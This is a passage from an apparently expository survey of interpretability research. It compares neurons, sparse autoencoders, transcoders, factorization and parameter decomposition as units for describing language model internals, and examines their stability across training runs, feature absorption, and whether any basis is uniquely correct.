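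Comparing Jacobians instead needs no correction. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone did equally well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In later layers, the same number of pruned neurons matched or beat the whole transcoder.

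So the features that don't copy neurons seem to carry little information about how the layer responds to small changes. They could still describe larger changes correctly, which the Jacobian doesn't measure.

Neuron features are also more likely to reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two sparse autoencoders on the MLP output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They found a close match in the second autoencoder for 83.4% of the neuron features in the first, compared with 1.2% of the remaining features. This test used a looser cut-off of 0.5 for neuron features and only two training runs.

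The contrast depends on the type of dictionary. In a JumpReLU transcoder for the same layer, about 67,000 features reappeared in a second run, but the dictionary had only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features were stable without copying any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features are, so it is too early to treat everything except the neuron features as an artifact of training.

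### What neurons miss

The evidence for neurons comes mostly from the later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activations in the earliest layers and for more than half from the middle of the model onwards. In the circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced, neuron features made up at most a third of the features in the early layers of any model.

The advantage of transcoders over neurons is also clearest in early layers. The researchers chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked in the first six layers for the single unit that best detected each pair. The test included text with only one of the two words, so a unit that responded to "security" alone would produce false positives. They then checked whether the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6%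 of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

The neurons contain the information needed to detect word pairs. A classifier using a single first-layer neuron scored 0.89 at this task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one using a single transcoder feature scored 0.99. With eight neurons or eight features, the classifiers scored above 0.99. Early layers seem to spread each word pair over several neurons, as one would expect if they store many rare features in superposition.

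Some transcoders find word pairs less well. One for Qwen 3 4B, trained with the Matryoshka method, succeeded for 21.7% of the pairs, and a similar one trained without that method succeeded for 2.6%. Both did better than the model's neurons, which succeeded for 0.6%.

Neurons do better in Gemma 4 26B, where they matched 20.1% of the pairs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLP layers side by side and uses only a few of them for each token. The result fits the earlier finding by Korznikov and colleagues that neurons become clearer in very wide, sparsely active layers. Many large models now use mixtures of experts, so their neurons may be easier to read than those of the smaller models in most of these studies.

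Another weakness of neurons appears at lower activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and asked which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

For this reason, a transcoder feature may be cleaner than the neuron it copies. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, these features were typically active about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same contexts. Sometimes a transcoder also combines neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also has other meanings. The transcoder has features that mix two to four neurons and respond specifically to red.

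### Scoring neurons as if they were learned features

Ye and colleagues gave neurons the same tests that researchers use for sparse autoencoders, a collection called SAEBench. They scored all of a layer's neurons, and also a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons on each token. These are their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Untrained model |
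|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Finding units for known concepts | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

They conclude that neurons are nearly as interpretable as learned features, and that the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds and layers. Neurons also show little absorption, in which a specific feature stops a general one from activating.

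The table is less favourable to neurons than that conclusion suggests. An untrained model scores 0.679 for interpretability. Using all neurons improves on that by 0.031, and the sparse autoencoder improves on all neurons by a further 0.072. Keeping only ten neurons nearly closes the gap with the autoencoder, but those ten reproduce only 16% of the variation in the layer's output. Neither set of neurons matches the autoencoder's features on both interpretability and completeness.

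One of the researchers also examined 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind each unit was, using the ten texts that activated it most. The researcher found a meaning for 14 of the neurons, 18 of the top-10 neurons, 15 of the autoencoder's features and 27 of the transcoder's. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for simple patterns, such as a particular word. The autoencoder's features were no clearer than neurons, whereas Bricken and colleagues found a very different result in their one-layer model. This evidence is limited because one person judged only 200 units and saw only the texts that activated them most.

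### Finding a known concept

If learned features match a model's concepts better than neurons do, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Researchers detect concepts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared probes that use up to 128 autoencoder features with ordinary probes that use the model's whole hidden state.

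They tested whether autoencoders would help someone who already had good ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, with and without autoencoder probes among the candidates, then measured its performance on new data. Adding the autoencoder probes slightly reduced the average score. It didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other, although a set of meaningful features ought to be most useful in these cases. Autoencoder probes also did worse than ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong.

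A learned feature can be narrower than its description. A feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. It detected the English phrase and was inactive on the French one.

These results count against autoencoder features for detection, but they aren't evidence for single neurons, because the ordinary probes used the whole hidden state. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons directly with learned dictionaries on the same 113 tasks, in nine pairings. When each side was limited to its single best unit for each task, neurons clearly won on 70 to 87 tasks in every pairing, and dictionaries clearly won on 6 to 18.

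That is a surprisingly large win, but a unit can be good at detecting a concept without representing it. For example, the neurons that detected word pairs fairly well were most active on text that didn't contain those pairs. The probing results show that information is at least as accessible in neurons as in learned features, but not whether anyone could understand a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most.

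The case against neurons is therefore narrower than it was in 2023. Neurons are poor units for picking out specific, rare properties in early layers, and their weaker activations often have mixed meanings. In later layers, strong activations of single neurons seem to be about as good a starting point for tracing circuits as learned features, and using them adds no reconstruction error and doesn't require training a dictionary.

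### Why a good circuit can still be hard to read

Faithfulness and completeness measure what a set of units does together, not what each unit means. A circuit containing every neuron in the model would score perfectly on both without explaining anything about how the model works.

Arora and colleagues listed the neurons in one of their agreement circuits with automatically generated descriptions, many of which seem unrelated to grammar. One is about production processes in chemistry, and another is about the word "Times". Sometimes a neuron has a clear meaning but its description is poor. A neuron in layer 17 had a vague label about qualities and categories, but when the researchers read the examples that activated it most strongly, they found that it responds to plural nouns in several languages. Other neurons may have several meanings, of which the task uses only one. The researchers say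 that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need better descriptions and some way of grouping them.

A circuit for a whole task may also hide large differences between examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. In each of five models, they took the top 10% of neurons for each example. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit were also in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples.

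The recurring 4% is still around a thousand neurons, because the top 10% contains between 23,000 and 35,000. That is several times as many as the agreement task needed. These recurring neurons mattered for most tasks. Ablating them reduced accuracy on their own task by 27 to 29 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's recurring neurons. The 4% figure may be low partly because a 10% cut-off includes many unimportant neurons.

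The choice of attribution method is a more serious problem. Li and Subramani ran the whole analysis once with RelP and once with a version of integrated gradients. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. Someone trying to explain how a model does a task would therefore examine mostly different neurons depending on the method.

The problem remained when Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. These features recurred across examples only slightly more often than neurons did, and their circuits were about as specific to each task as neuron circuits were.

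## Does a second training run find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries of features. If the network has a definite set of features and the method finds them, the dictionaries should agree. When the dictionaries differ, a statement such as "this model has a feature for court citations" depends partly on the random starting weights.

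For a single model, neurons pass this test trivially, because nobody has to train anything to find them. They can only differ between models.

### Two models, two dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer language model with the same architecture and data but a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and then trained a new autoencoder on it. The seventh neuron in one model doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other, so they couldn't compare the features' directions. Instead, for each of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, they found the feature in the second dictionary whose activations on the same text correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way.

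The gap is large, but the comparison slightly favours the features, because each feature's best match came from thousands of candidates and each neuron's from only 512.

Features that respond to the same text don't always seem to have the same effects. The activations of the Arabic feature and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on logits across the whole vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. Another matched pair responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on logits were negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows "pone", and their other effects are on tokens to which the model already gave very low probability. The matched features agreed much better when Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually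 came next.

They acknowledged that the method itself might consistently produce the features that recur. Two models with the same architecture and data are also the easiest case for finding a match. A poor match could mean that the models learned different features, or that the autoencoders divided the same features differently. Some of the features they found also resemble single neurons in their earlier SoLU models, including ones for base64, hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals. This is useful independent evidence because those neurons were found without an autoencoder.

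A new model needs a new autoencoder, so researchers can't change the model's seed alone. Changing only the autoencoder's seed is easy, and later studies did this by retraining the autoencoder on the same model.

### Changing only the autoencoder's seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 units and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features one-to-one across the two autoencoders so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least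 0.7.

Two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features, even though the criterion was fairly generous, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 units each, trained from different seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

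Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a similarity of 0.10 to it and responds to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a single run can miss features that a person would consider meaningful.

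Agreement between runs depends heavily on the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added units or allowed more of them to be active, and rose when they trained for longer. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should make consistency a priority. They reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries by choosing the design carefully, though that average can still leave many individual features without a close match.

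### What the unstable features are

Comparing two runs shows only whether a feature reappeared once. To estimate how often each feature reappears, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Each had 16,384 units and was trained on the same activations from the middle of GPT-2, in the same order. For each feature in one autoencoder, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature.

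On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model, layer and dictionary size differed, and this test compared only the decoder directions.

The unstable features matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tend to detect fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

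Retraining also exposes a failure that interpretability scores can miss. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features again got high scores for their descriptions, but hardly any were stable. The stable features of the ordinary model therefore depend partly on what that model learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run, but a feature learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane and different runs learned different sets.

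In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run spanned much the same region as those from another, but this region had many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions it fills, was about 60% of the number available, compared with 80% for the stable features. Some of that difference may be because there were fewer unstable features. The explanation is plausible for some unstable features, but the researchers say they haven't shown it for all of them.

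The design of the autoencoder affected stability as much as it had for Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for three designs with about 60 active units:

| Design | Stable features | Unstable features | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The newer designs reproduce more of the variation but seem to have lost some repeatability in exchange. Gerasimov and colleagues found a way to avoid this loss, though it requires training several autoencoders. They pooled the features from all of them, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and used those as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new one reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

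Someone who wants to edit a model may need features that match in effect as well as in direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature changes the output of the image model DINOv2 in the same way as removing its counterpart in an autoencoder trained with another seed. The share of pairs that pass is higher in layer 11 than in layer 6. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with similar directions.

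### Does more data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one's features to those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For ReLU autoencoders, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

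By contrast, reconstruction was close to that of the reference even with 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the features would reappear. At that size, pairing features by encoder and by decoder still gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but the partners were often poor matches. In one ReLU example with moderate similarity, the smaller run's feature was about medical topics and its partner was about mathematical expressions and code.

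Ghosh and colleagues used one reference per configuration and didn't compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so we can't tell how much the overlap would grow with more data. If two such runs shared only 35% of their features, 29% would already be close to the limit. The runs also may not have been independent. In two of the three example pairs they list, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance among thousands of units, so the autoencoders probably started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might agree less.

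Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on up to 10 billion tokens. With more data, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### A larger dictionary gives different features

The researcher chooses the dictionary size, and it changes the features even more systematically than the seed does. In an example of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in a dictionary with 512 directions, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384.

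Two of the three features were easy to explain. One responds more to letters and the other more to digits. They make similar predictions, except that the digit feature predicts a non-digit next, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. It detects base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. Nobody had been looking for that distinction, so in this case the researchers learned something about the model from the larger dictionary.

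Splitting need not be a problem if the smaller dictionary summarizes the larger one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return less specific versions of that set. But they also saw features merge as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply split the features of a smaller one.

### Holes in general features

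Feature absorption, which Matryoshka autoencoders try to prevent, is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named and studied it in *A is for Absorption*. In one of their examples, a unit in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B appears to detect words starting with S. It responds to most of them but not to "short", which has its own unit.

As with the unit that stopped responding to "Lily", the cause is that one active unit incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features at right angles, and a word has both at strength 1. If each feature has its own unit, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the unit for "short" instead points halfway between the two features, it can represent the word just as well alone, at strength √2 ≈ 1.41.

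Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses the absorbed part. They trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" unit was only a fifth as similar to this direction as the main unit was, but it was about five times as active on the word, so it contributed roughly as much. Ablating the "short" unit greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the part of the unit that lay along the probe's direction, ablating the unit no longer had a significant effect.

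They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four units. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all of them perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general feature, the unit for the general feature stopped responding when both were present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity wasn't enough to remove it.

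One autoencoder had split "starts with L" into a unit for capital L and another for lower-case l. Anyone who finds both can use them together. The exceptions that absorption creates are less predictable, because they depend on which specific units the dictionary contains. Two runs could both have a unit for "starts with S" but with different exceptions. Comparing decoder directions might not reveal the difference. In the artificial experiment, the general unit's decoder direction was perfect, and only its encoder was wrong.

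### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the idea behind Bricken and colleagues' conjecture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be divided into smaller ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, which it calls stitching. A unit that improves the reconstruction is called novel, because it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. A unit that makes the reconstruction worse is called a reconstruction unit. The smaller autoencoder already represented the same information, so the stitched version counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper sorts units by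 their highest cosine similarity to any direction in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, units below 0.7 were mostly novel.

An autoencoder with 1,536 units had 657 that one with 768 lacked, including a unit for the phrase "make sure". On text that activated this unit, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. A small dictionary can therefore leave out features of a large one, rather than just summarizing them more coarsely. By adding the novel units and swapping groups of reconstruction units for their counterparts, Leask and colleagues went step by step from 768 units to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step.

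"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether units can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder, instead of on activations. This meta-autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It described the direction for Albert Einstein using directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the units of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

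This is good evidence that directions in large dictionaries share parts, and it fits the worry that sparsity rewards combinations such as "red triangle". It is weaker evidence that the model assembles Einstein from those parts. The meta-autoencoder reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes them unexplained. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. A model could therefore have a separate Einstein feature that points partly towards "scientist" because both make scientific words more likely.

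Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size suits every task, and they recommend trying several. They studied two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries. Their results still count against the idea that enlarging a dictionary will eventually produce the one correct list of features, because the larger dictionaries gained both missing features and composite ones.

### Is factorization more repeatable?

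The groups that non-negative matrix factorization finds also depend on how many are requested. In the earlier table of dog and grass activations, two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), fit the data exactly. With only one group, the best answer is proportional to (2, 1, 1), which mixes the two. Going from one group to two therefore replaces the first group, whereas PCA would keep (2, 1, 1) and add another direction. With three groups, NMF can fit the table in infinitely many ways, and the random start determines which one it returns, as it did with three groups in the A/B/C example.

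In practice, factorization has done well when researchers keep the number of groups fixed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared several methods, with 2,000 directions for DINOv2 activations. They matched the directions from four runs with different seeds and averaged their cosine similarity.

| Method | Similarity between runs | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
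| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Convex NMF, a form of semi-NMF, builds its directions from the data points, and the archetypal autoencoder borrows this idea. Fel and colleagues first summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, then require each direction to be a weighted average of those centres. A relaxed version allows a small correction to each average. These constraints keep directions from pointing far away from any activation the network produces. The method seems to combine the repeatability of factorization with the accuracy of an autoencoder.

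Two details make the high similarities less impressive. First, semi-NMF's directions are close together, which makes it easier to find a similar partner for each. Measured by stable rank, its dictionary effectively used about 5 independent directions, compared with about 6 for the archetypal dictionary and about 142 for TopK. Second, the published code starts the archetypal dictionary at the first cluster centres in the list. If the centres are the same in every run, so is the starting dictionary, whereas an ordinary autoencoder starts with a random one. Some of the agreement may come from this shared start rather than from the restriction on directions.

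Fel and colleagues also made images by combining four objects from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each method had a unit that detected each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 83% for semi-NMF, 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder. Always answering "absent" would score 56% to 80%, depending on the size of the set, so the first two scores are poor. Semi-NMF was far more repeatable than TopK but hardly better at finding the objects.

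### When is a sparse description unique?

Barez and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if it recovers the true directions and strengths that produced the activations, apart from their order and scale. Mathematicians have proved that sparse descriptions are unique under certain conditions.

The simplest case is a known dictionary. Its coherence μ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of its directions. Suppose an activation vector has an exact description with k active features. If

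k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

then no other description with k or fewer active features exists. In the A/B/C example, μ is 0.71 and the right-hand side is 1.2, so the guarantee covers only one feature at a time. This is why C alone and A with B could produce the same vector.

Spaces with more dimensions allow lower coherence, but not low enough for the guarantee to cover the autoencoders in these studies. With 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035 however the directions are arranged, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. Gerasimov and colleagues' main autoencoders used 64. A single pair of directions with a similarity of one third or more lowers the limit to one active feature, and splitting produces groups of similar features that could easily include such a pair.

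Recovery can succeed without the guarantee, because the formula covers the worst possible combination of features. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data were well outside the range that the guarantee covers, and TopK still recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common.

An autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the strengths, so the data must also contain enough different combinations of features. Without further assumptions, an autoencoder, like NMF, can't reliably separate two features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). There are general guarantees that don't depend on assumptions about how the data arose, but they apply to reformulated versions of the problem, not to ordinary dictionary learning (*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, 2026).

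Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the autoencoder's loss, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the usual encoder is probably too simple to compute the descriptions that the uniqueness proofs are about. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an autoencoder trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same features as the amount of data grows. But their theorem assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features, and both assumptions are in doubt for real models.

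Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in large language models because their features are correlated. They describe recent work that instead fine-tunes the model together with an autoencoder whose directions must stay at right angles to each other. The resulting description is unique, but it applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

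## What would make one basis the right one?

Even a proof that a layer has only one sparse description wouldn't show that the network uses it. Researchers also mean at least three different things by the "right" basis. Some think a network has a definite set of features, which a good enough method would find. Others look for the parts of the mechanism that computes the output, whether those are neurons or pieces of the weights. A third group thinks the right basis depends on what the description is for. Barez and colleagues list this question of interpretation versus truth among the field's open problems.

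### A definite set of features

This view underlies Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which they call the model's "true features". They suggest that many of these features form clusters with similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad unit. If so, choosing exactly the right dictionary size would matter less than it seems.

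The conjecture would also explain some odd units. Some units in small dictionaries responded to a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, wherever it appeared. This is odd because the model can learn what usually follows "P" without its MLP layer. Larger dictionaries had many units for "P" in different contexts, each with a different effect on the model's prediction of the next token.

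They took no side on whether models are literally made of features, but they thought the matching features in a second model suggested that features exist in some sense beyond a single network.

The main reason for doubt is that sparsity favors units that represent combinations of features, so a larger dictionary may only return more specific combinations. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of units for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. One unit for "the" and one for physics would seem more natural, and they acknowledge that the L1 penalty may push the autoencoder away from that solution.

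One argument for treating combinations as features is that the model may need them. In a one-layer model, the effects of separate features on a token's logit roughly add up. Suppose "the" and a physics context each raise the logit of "Lagrangian" by 2, so together they raise it by 4. If the best prediction after "the" in a physics text needs a rise of 6, some part of the model has to respond to the two together. This shows that some combinations could be real features, but not that every combination in a dictionary is.

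If there is a definite list of features, dictionaries should eventually stop changing as they get larger and better trained, and runs with different seeds should agree more. So far, Paulo and Belrose have found less agreement between runs with larger dictionaries, although longer training increased it. Bricken and colleagues allowed that there may be no correct number of features, for instance if some features vary continuously.

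### The parts of the mechanism

Sparse autoencoders describe the vectors that a network produces, but not the weights that compute them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to search for them there. Neurons are one way to divide up the weights, and the circuit results show that they can work well. Parameter decomposition instead learns how to divide the weights.

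Suppose a layer turns the input (x, y) into (3x + y, x + 3y). We can write it as the sum of two simpler parts:

- Part P reads x + y and adds twice that amount to both outputs.
- Part Q reads x − y, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), only one of the two parts, P or Q, contributes to each output. For (1, 1), P produces the whole output, (4, 4). Splitting the layer into its two output neurons would help less, because both neurons are active on both kinds of input.

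In general, the method writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where part c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. Neurons are the special case in which each u_c is one neuron's axis. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can look for mechanisms in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced this approach, points out that singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, can't do that. Researchers had also applied NMF to the weights of image classifiers in 2021, but without requiring that the network need only a few simple parts on each input.

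*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute needed to apply the idea. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then scaled it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They train the parts to meet four conditions.

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
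3. The output stays the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed, wholly or partly.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

To enforce the third condition, training searches for the removals that damage the output most. Without this search, two parts could cancel each other out on an input and both look unneeded, although removing just one would badly damage the output. The condition should also discourage feature splitting. If the decomposition contained two full copies of one mechanism, one meant for letters and the other for digits, the digit copy would count as unneeded on a letter, but leaving it in would double the output.

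Bushnaq and colleagues found that their parts split less than transcoder features and were about as interpretable. They also used their understanding of the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

Weights have no unique decomposition either. If the inputs in the example were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), separate parts for reading x and y would be better. The method therefore relies on a preference for few, simple parts, much as an autoencoder relies on a preference for sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that calling the parts "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

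The parts found by parameter decomposition must satisfy much tighter constraints than a dictionary of activations. They must add up to the network's weights, and the network's output must hold up under the most damaging removals of supposedly unneeded parts that training can find. The method has also recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. But it assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If large models turned out to need nearly all their parts on every input, or if reruns gave different decompositions that met the constraints equally well, there would be little reason to treat any one decomposition as the network's actual mechanisms.

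### A description for a purpose

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats grouping neurons as an interface design decision. Any grouping small enough for a person to use loses information, so the designer has to decide what to keep. Someone explaining one photograph may want six groups that are easy to look at, while an engineer who plans to edit the weights needs units whose effects add up correctly, even if there are thousands.

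On this view, people choose the purpose, but a basis can still fail to serve it. If a group is supposed to show what caused the network's answer, removing that group should change the answer. A satisfying story isn't enough, because it can be false, like some of the descriptions from Heap and colleagues' random networks.

A single basis that did best at everything would count against this view, but nobody has found one. For example, single neurons did better than learned features at detecting known concepts, while transcoder features were much better at picking out word pairs. This supports the view only weakly, because we would see the same mixed results if a right basis existed but nobody had found it yet.

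### Features with more than one dimension

Researchers who disagree about the right basis have mostly agreed that a feature is a single direction with a strength. Days of the week are a possible exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts of a place's location. Points spread around a unit circle don't split in either way, because a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

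To look for such features, they grouped the directions of GPT-2 autoencoders into 1,000 clusters and examined the activations that each cluster reconstructs. In three clusters, the activations lay in order around a circle, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a measure of how hard they are to reduce.

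They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did better on the 144 month questions, with Mistral answering 125 correctly and Llama 143. The intervention on weekdays had three steps.

1. Fit a linear map from the activations on the day's token to a circle, where day number α lies at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
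2. Replace the day's point with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves towards the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the target day. Everything outside the two circular dimensions was an average, so those dimensions must have carried the information about the day. When the researchers tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

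The intervention doesn't establish Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circles are the fundamental units of computation in these tasks, because a model could store the day on a circle and do the arithmetic some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but doesn't add by moving around it. To work out what month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 mechanism as for other sums, and then converts 14 to February.

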